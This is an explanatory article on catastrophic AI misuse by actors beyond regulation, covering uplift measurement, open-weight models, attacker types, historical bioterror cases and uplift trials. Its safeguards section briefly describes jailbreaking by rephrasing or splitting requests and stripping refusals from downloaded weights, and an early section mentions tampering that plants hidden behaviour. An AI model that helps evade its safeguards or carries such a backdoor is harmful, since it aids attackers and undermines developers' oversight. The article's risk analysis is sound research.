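# Catastrophic misuse of advanced AI by actors beyond government control

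## What is catastrophic misuse of AI, and which actors can regulation not reach?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm on a very large scale. The concern is mostly with general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text, images and other data and can then do many different tasks, from answering chemistry questions to writing software. Researchers and lawmakers call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models". Most of the debate is about two kinds of attack: releasing a biological or chemical weapon, and disabling computer systems that many people depend on. In both, help from a model might replace some of the training an attacker would otherwise need.

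Several governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build frontier models. These rules work well on firms with an office, a bank account and a reputation, but badly on actors beyond regulation. Such actors are people, groups or states that a given government's AI rules can neither deter nor compel, because they hide, ignore the law or are in another jurisdiction.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

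The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. The report surveys the science, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. In malicious use, or misuse, a person intentionally uses the system to help cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended, as when it invents a medical fact or writes faulty code. The report counts loss of control as a malfunction and defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs, come from wide adoption and can arise even when nobody intends harm and the system works properly.

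Misuse needs to be distinguished from malfunction because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Making a model more accurate reduces malfunctions but also makes it more useful to anyone who means harm, and a perfectly reliable and obedient model would be the most useful to them.

Some cases resemble both misuse and malfunction, and Bengio and colleagues say that their categories overlap. They describe tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden behavior that appears later. To a company that relies on the model, the result would look like a malfunction, but it would count as misuse because someone intended it. Whether tampering is feasible in practice is still an open question.

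### How large is "catastrophic"?

A common threshold for catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. California's Senate Bill 53, a statute on frontier models, uses this threshold; its text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center also adopts the figures.

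The threshold of more than 50 people is a convention. In an earlier draft of the Californian bill, it was more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and it was halved although the weapons covered stayed the same. The final wording also treats death and serious injury alike, so an attack that put 51 people in hospital and killed none of them would qualify. A billion dollars of damage would also qualify, even if nobody were hurt.

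Some writers use "catastrophic" to mean far greater harm than this. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is about weapons that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be roughly two million times as deadly as an attack that killed 51. Evidence that AI could help with an attack of the smaller size is therefore only weak evidence that it could help with one of the larger size. Doubts about the extinction scenario are also not, by themselves, a reason to dismiss the risk of the smaller attack.

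The legal definition also differs from the idea of misuse in some cases. The Californian definition includes a model that evades its developer's control, even though there may be no human attacker. It covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack in which a gang steered a model through every step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although it would clearly be catastrophic misuse.

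### Uplift and marginal risk

A model that answers a dangerous question has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous, since the same answer may be in a library. As an analogy, suppose that 100 people who have never baked try to make sourdough bread with a chatbot's help, and 60 succeed. If only 5 of 100 other beginners succeed with flour, water and no instructions, the chatbot seems to multiply success by 12. If 50 of 100 succeed with a search engine, cookbooks and videos, the chatbot multiplies success by 1.2. The chatbot's actual effect is the 1.2, because beginners have the internet whether or not the chatbot exists.

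This difference is uplift: how much better someone performs a harmful task with an AI model than with the internet, books and ordinary software alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI),

where a value of 1 means that the model did not help. They insist that the people without AI keep their search engines and documents, because an artificially deprived comparison group would inflate the result. They also want a further test in which the model works by itself. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether people and model achieved something together or whether the participants merely passed on what the model would have produced anyway.

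When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues read that as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have, and think it calls for the closest scrutiny. That seems right for a large experiment, but in a small one, zero successes may only mean that the experimenters recruited too few people to see a rare success. The ratio also does not show the absolute success rate. U is 5 whether successes rise from 1 to 5 in 10,000 attempts or from 15 to 75 in 100, though a security service would worry about these two cases very differently.

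Marginal risk, a related but separate idea, is the risk a model adds to what existing tools, including other AI models, already make possible. Suppose ten equally capable models are free to download and a company releases an eleventh. The new model might give a novice, someone with no training in the relevant field, real uplift compared with using the internet alone. Its marginal risk could still be close to zero, because the same novice could have used one of the other ten. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it can be misleading over a long series of releases. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can compound, so that each new model looks acceptable compared with the last while the total risk climbs.

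The choice of baseline already matters in law. Senate Bill 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that the information was available in a textbook, but not by showing that it was available from a rival's chatbot.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and safeguards

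A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. What an outsider can do with a model depends on who holds its weights.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and users send requests through an app or their own software. The provider can see the traffic, close an account, or fix a weakness for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on a private computer and modify them. (Many people call these models "open source", but developers often keep the training data and code to themselves.) Other arrangements fall in between. For example, some companies let customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights.

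Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters (usually smaller AI systems) that check inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for patterns that suggest someone is preparing an attack. Users try to get around these safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the safeguards miss it. Bengio and colleagues note that rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works, which is why developers layer several safeguards.

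A model's refusals come from training and so are part of its weights, while filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads the model therefore avoids the filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusals by training the model on further examples. The developer cannot take back a release. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle to casual users but not to a determined person who already has a copy.

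Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers can examine the models, hospitals can run them without sending patients' data to another company, and people with little money can adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people will fairly soon be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones and run them without the supervision that hosted models have.

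Anyone who stole the weights of a hosted frontier model would have the most capable system available and could remove its refusals. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. 80,000 Hours expects that a terrorist group or rogue state would get hold of a powerful model through theft, jailbreaking or open weights, though it thinks this is less likely than control by large companies and major governments.

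### The actors

The people and organisations who might attempt such harm have different goals, and what could stop them depends a great deal on those goals.

**Lone individuals** act out of a grievance, a private ideology or a wish to be remembered. Most have a home computer, modest savings and no scientific training, so they stand to gain the most from a model that can explain the science and correct their mistakes. Frontier AI law places no duties on them. Senate Bill 53 applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Criminal law does cover individual attackers, but the threat of later punishment means little to someone who expects to die in the attack. A person who plans alone also has no accomplice who might reveal the plan.

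**Terrorist groups** want leverage over a government or victory for their cause. They can raise money, divide up the work and recruit someone with a relevant degree, but each recruit is another potential informer. A model that replaced the recruit would remove that risk. A new prohibition barely changes the legal position of a group that is already illegal, and some groups live in territory where no government that wants to stop them has police.

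**Criminal organisations** stand apart because they want money, and mass killing is usually unprofitable. Catastrophic harm from them is easier to imagine as a by-product, for instance when extortion software spreads from one company to a region's hospitals. They are far more skilled in computing and fraud than in biology, and they can reinvest what they steal. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They escape regulation by using false identities and living in countries that will not extradite them. Because they seek profit, a defence that merely makes attacks unprofitable may be enough to stop them.

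**Insiders with scientific training** are harder to classify as within or beyond the reach of regulation. A resentful or radicalised researcher may have doctoral knowledge, access to an employer's laboratory and a legitimate account with an AI company. Such a person needs little instruction, so a model may help more by saving time than by supplying knowledge. Experts disagree about whether AI adds more to the danger from trained people or from novices. The insider lives within the jurisdiction but breaks no AI rule until a late stage, because the dangerous request looks like ordinary work. Reserving sensitive capabilities for vetted institutions does not solve the problem, since the insider would pass the vetting.

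**Foreign states and the groups they sponsor** have the most money and skill. They want military advantage, intelligence or the means to frighten a rival, and they can train their own models or use professional spies to steal someone else's. A domestic AI statute hardly applies to them. Under a bill to amend New York's RAISE Act, for example, a frontier developer must be a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a foreign ministry of defence would not count. States are easier to deter with threats of retaliation than lone attackers are, because states have territory, trade and armed forces to lose. Sponsored groups weaken that deterrent because the sponsor can deny its involvement.

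### Whom the regulator can still reach

A regulator that cannot reach these actors may still reach the developer that trained the model, the distributor that hosts it or offers it for download, or the target, such as a hospital network, an electricity company or a city's population. If the attacker wants a biological weapon, the regulator may also reach the suppliers of the necessary materials and equipment.

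Most frontier AI law already places duties on companies that have no wish to hurt anyone, in the hope that their precautions will hinder people who do. A developer can test a model before release and guard its weights against theft. A website can refuse to distribute a version altered for harmful ends. Firms that make DNA to order can check the sequences customers request, and a hospital can keep offline copies of its records so that extortionists have less leverage.

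Jurisdiction limits each of these differently. The New York bill covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a foreign company that wants customers there has a reason to comply. A foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and sells nothing in New York has much less reason to comply, even if the bill covers its models. Suppliers may also be abroad. Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle to protecting targets, because the people and systems a government wants to protect are mostly on its own territory, where it can set rules and spend money without first finding the attacker.

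## Why might AI let a few people cause mass harm?

The argument for worrying about catastrophic misuse runs as follows:

1. Some people want to kill or injure a great many others.
2. Most of them lack the skill to do it.
3. AI supplies skill cheaply to anyone who can use a capable model.
4. A single success is enough for a catastrophe.
5. So wider access to capable AI raises the risk of a catastrophe.

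Much of this reasoning predates concerns about AI misuse. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) finds the same reasoning in debates of the 1970s, when scientists had learned to move DNA between organisms, and restates it for a generic "Technology X". X makes a dangerous pathogen easier and cheaper to produce and easier to hide from the authorities, so terrorists will probably use X. The article accepts that some people are determined to cause mass destruction and that biology is one way to do it. But it doubts that new technologies make such attacks as easy as the warnings assume, or that making an attack easier makes it likely.

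People have given such warnings for about fifty years, and in that time no terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a pathogen. This counts somewhat against the argument, but less against the version about AI. The earlier techniques were useful mainly to people with training, and the claim about AI is that it can replace that training.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues apply the argument to AI in the malicious use chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skill and access to make one, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude. Proportionality is a strong assumption because it holds only if the people AI adds are as capable, on average, as those who could already do the work.

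### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives the argument its most general form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than particular care.

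He illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. Some people would have used the bomb and destroyed many cities.

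Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Lawmakers use a far lower threshold of 50 casualties.

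Bostrom argues that some people would want to cause mass harm, mostly because the world's population is so large. If one person in ten million had the motive, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Everyone else is protected because hardly any of the 800 could act on it. AI might enlarge the group of people able to cause mass harm until it includes some of those who want to.

The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. The premise that one success is enough is therefore most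 plausible for weapons that spread by themselves. Nerve gas and anthrax do not pass from person to person, so each attack harms only the people it reaches directly, though that can still mean more than 50 casualties.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post in reply, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series that shows it. This is a fair challenge for guns and hacking, which cause harm on many scales, so a trend should be visible. It is weaker for engineered pandemics, because there would be no trend in the data before the first one happened.

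*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* makes a related objection that a serious but survivable attack would probably come before a civilisation-ending one. Governments would then clamp down so hard that a second attack became much more difficult. The worst scenarios would therefore require attackers to skip the intermediate stage, which the article considers possible but not very likely. The objection works well if attacks grow gradually in size. But a contagious pathogen could skip the intermediate stage, since the same release might fizzle out or spread worldwide. A clampdown also couldn't recall any open-weight model that attackers had already downloaded.

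### What past attackers lacked

Past cases can help show whether skill is what would-be attackers lack, but there are few of them. The most informative is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect that expected the end of the world and tried to bring it about. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, it ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme ever uncovered. In 1993 its members released anthrax in Tokyo but harmed nobody. The attacks failed so completely that the police learned of them only two years later, while investigating the sect for something else.

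On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Aum thus failed with biological weapons but at least partly succeeded with chemical ones, under the same leaders and with the same money and motive.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues examined the sect's difficulties with chemical and biological weapons. They drew on long interviews with former members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said at the launch of the first edition that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's chief chemist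 had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had been a graduate student in virology, but the sect wanted him to work with bacteria.

The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, attempted something less ambitious. In 1984 they contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, hoping to keep local voters at home on election day. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. The nurse who ran the commune's medical services organised it. Her training was enough for this kind of attack, but the harm was limited. If a stay in hospital counts as a serious injury, the number of serious injuries fell just short of the threshold of more than 50.

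In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army for many years. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had all the skill that an AI model might supply. He may not have wanted many deaths, since some of the letters included advice to take penicillin.

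These cases fit the premise about skill reasonably well. The group with the most destructive aims lacked the ability in biology, and the most able attacker apparently had more limited aims. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from such history that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Another explanation is that few people want to use disease as a weapon, since terrorists mostly prefer simple methods such as guns and bombs. There have been too few attacks to tell how much each explanation contributes. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum, so a motivated group may keep trying.

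### The risk chain

An attacker has to get several things right in a row, and this makes the effect of AI harder to predict than the five-step argument suggests. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps, from the intention to the release. Anyone who fails at one step fails altogether. If the steps are independent, then

expected attacks = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

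where p₁ is the chance of passing the first step, p₂ the chance of passing the second, and so on up to the last of n steps.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that attackers' power, which includes such things as resources, follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. They also assume that an attacker's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. This chance is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

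Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who each have a 10% chance of completing any step of an attack, and ten strong actors who each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes one step, the weak actors would carry out 1,000 attacks on average and the strong ones nine. With three steps, the weak actors would carry out ten and the strong ones about seven. With five steps, the weak actors would carry out 0.1 and the strong ones almost six. Attacks with many steps therefore favour strong actors, even when weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same result in general form. They find that if an attack occurs, a powerful actor probably carried it out, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. A technology that let attackers skip steps would therefore increase the expected number of attacks and the share carried out by weak actors.

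Another purely illustrative example applies the chain to AI. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack. Of these, 1% obtain the necessary knowledge, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those release the result effectively. The expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05. Now suppose that AI raises the share who obtain the knowledge from 1% to 20%, or from 10 people to 200. How much the expected number of attacks rises depends on how many of the additional 190 people succeed in the laboratory.

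| Scenario | People with the knowledge | Expected laboratory successes | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| AI; newcomers as able in the laboratory as the original ten | 200 | 10 | 1.0 |
| AI; newcomers a tenth as able | 200 | 1.45 | 0.145 |
| AI; newcomers always fail in the laboratory | 200 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Depending on how risk is assumed to change with access to knowledge, the same improvement in access could multiply the risk by twenty, multiply it by about three or leave it unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that risk rises in proportion to access, which gives the factor of twenty. If the expected number of successful attacks is 1.0 and the 1,000 people act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%, compared with about 5% without AI.

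Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most. In the formula, raising a step's success rate from 90% to 100% increases the total by only a ninth, but raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies the total by twenty. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model helps with the steps where most attackers currently fail than to ask how much it knows about biology.

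Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, estimated how a chatbot might change the expected deaths from a biological attack. He divided an attack into five steps and used results from an OpenAI experiment in which biosecurity experts scored participants' written answers for each step. Half of the participants had a chatbot and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as if they were chances of success, multiplied them across the five steps in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed 100,000 deaths for each successful attack. The expected harm was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

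Those totals correspond to chances of success of 0.5% and 1.7%. Raising the average chance of success at each step from about 35% to 44% would produce that difference, so modest help at every step can add up to a large effect. But multiplication also magnifies random noise, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. Walsh acknowledges that a good written plan is still far from a working weapon. His figures illustrate how small gains multiply across steps, and are not an estimate of lives at risk.

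AI could also raise the expected harm by making each attack worse, for example by helping someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Walsh considered this largely unproven in 2024. In one example he gives, a machine-learning method improved a biological molecule nearly 29 times as much as a traditional method did. But the machine-learning method took more than a year to develop, and the traditional method could have gone through further rounds in that time. On a second, very similar task, the best-performing version of the machine-learning method did no better than the traditional one. Walsh suggests assuming, until someone shows otherwise, that AI changes how quickly engineers reach a result rather than how bad the result can be.

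A more radical objection is that the hardest step comes after the laboratory work. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that how a new organism spreads depends mainly on the environment it enters, and that nobody can calculate this from the organism's design. A developer would have to find out through slow and expensive testing. Montague thinks this is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that AI cannot help because the necessary data do not exist. If Montague is right, only an actor with great resources could make a new agent capable of a global catastrophe.

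If Montague is right, most of the 800 people in the illustration of Bostrom's residual would still pose no global threat, whatever information their chatbots gave them. But he has no empirical data on the capabilities in question, so his argument, including his multiplier, is theoretical. It also concerns new agents with worldwide effects and does little to rule out smaller attacks with known agents. In contrast to his view, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), holds that agents capable of causing a pandemic are about as lethal as nuclear weapons and will be far more accessible.

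### The objection from tacit knowledge

The bottom row of the table, in which newcomers learn the theory and then always fail, is close to what many scholars of weapons programmes would expect. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. An experienced microbiologist may notice that a culture looks wrong without being able to say exactly why, while someone who has only read about the procedure may miss the problem or not know what to change.

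In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, as well as Aum's. All had far more money and staff than a lone attacker could hope for, yet by her account their results were disappointing, partly because crucial skills existed only in the heads of particular people. The programmes also had organisational problems. People working on different phases of a project need to work closely together, but secrecy keeps them apart, and managers who cannot check results have to trust their subordinates' reports.

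Synthetic biology attempts to make the engineering of organisms more like other kinds of engineering. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argue that if tacit knowledge still matters in the field, outsiders will not find it easy to use, and there is less reason to fear that they will misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* similarly argues that the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

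The objection about tacit knowledge is strong against a chatbot that only recites a procedure, but weaker against one that coaches the user. After a failed experiment, the user can describe what happened, get suggestions about likely causes, and return with the results of the next attempt, which is not possible with a textbook. Much of what people call tacit knowledge might be knowledge that experts could put into words if someone asked them the right question at the right moment.

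Some evidence supports this. 80,000 Hours cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on which several frontier models outperformed human virologists. It quotes Epoch AI, a research organisation, as saying that the test lends credibility to fears about amateurs because it is difficult and focuses on tacit knowledge of virology. However, someone who can pick the right answer to a written question about a failed experiment may still be unable to fix the experiment, since advice cannot replace manual skill. Experiments in which novices work in a real laboratory test this more directly.

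AI could also ease some of the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because a group that uses a model in place of recruits has fewer people to coordinate in secret. The group would still have to buy equipment and do the physical work.

The other reply is about people who already have some training, and with it much of the tacit knowledge, rather than complete novices. Audrey Kurth Cronin writes in CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal published at West Point, that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, proxies of hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. Sandberg and Nelson's finding about long chains is also a reason to focus on the more capable actors.

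In the illustrative chain, if AI raised the laboratory success of the original ten people from 5% to 10%, the expected number of attacks would double to 0.1 without any newcomers. It would take 100 newcomers, each a tenth as able as the original ten, to add as much. Trained people who want mass harm are rare, and an expert in exactly the right field may gain little from a model, but someone trained in a neighbouring field could gain more. Endo, for example, was a virologist trying to grow bacteria, and Aum was missing something like a patient adviser on bacteria.

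## Do experiments show that AI helps people make biological weapons?

Several research groups have tested whether a chatbot can be that kind of adviser. They cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have them write plans, answer difficult biology questions, or do laboratory work with harmless materials that requires similar skills. Most studies measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. People with AI do much better on computer tasks, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear difference.

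### The first trials

The early experiments tested planning on paper. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 36 people with different levels of training to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without a chatbot, and plans made with another scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

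The OpenAI experiment that Walsh reused also dates from 2024. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 points from GPT-4 and the students 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. These results were weak evidence even in 2024, because experiments with groups of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, and they are weaker now because current models are far more capable than the ones RAND and OpenAI tested.

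### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several frontier models from the first half of 2025 and compare the answers.

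AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 3.5 in the plain ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.

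On the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22%. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight question sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

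The models usually did better alone than with a novice. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25%, experts 33% and the models alone 49%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, yet those who deferred more tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have largely measured how faithfully people pass on a model's answers, which is enough for a written test but not for growing cells.

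The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given all the novices the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, a novice who can find the right paper needs a model less than the other results suggest. But this part of the study was flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

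Novices with AI were more confident, but when they reported being completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. The results on written questions also come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than a typical novice would.

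Models have improved since then. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reports that every model it tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based tasks. Two models from 2026 made no mistakes in writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. That skill could eventually matter a good deal because a robot can replace some manual work. A lone attacker would first need access to one, though. SecureBio tested the models by themselves, so its results do not show what a novice would achieve with them.

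The tests are also becoming less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. They add that recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. Checking whether those tasks are relevant in practice requires experiments in which people do laboratory work.

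### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small early experiment. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a wet lab to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. OpenAI provided the models, according to the laboratory.

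Three of the five people with AI completed the three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded, compared with two without according to the study's counts, or three according to its text. Scientists also helped volunteers in both groups who were stuck, which would tend to hide any effect of AI.

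The pilot was more useful for showing how AI fails in practice. An early version used a video and speech chatbot that kept giving instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on observing how AI helps or hinders people. They think people differ too much, and laboratory studies are too hard to run, for statistical tests to be worth pursuing.

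Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a large trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so many knew some of the theory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

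The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had AI.

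Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without. Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
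| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Too few people succeeded for the bottom row to show that AI was useless. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate from 5.2% to 7.8% and put that group ahead of the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

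Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. Their best estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range includes the possibility that AI has no effect or makes success less likely, but the probability that AI helps at all is about 86% under the same model. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

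The upper end of the range makes a fivefold or tenfold uplift very unlikely for an average novice using mid-2025 models on such tasks. This should reassure anyone worried that chatbots had already turned beginners into virologists. It offers little reassurance to anyone worried that AI raises a small risk by half, which is close to the best estimate.

Active Site says that the result surprised many experts. Before it was known, biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Both figures were far too high, so the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is. They also expected the AI group to be 2.25 times as likely to finish as the internet group. The trial does not rule out that ratio, so they may or may not have been wrong about how much AI helps.

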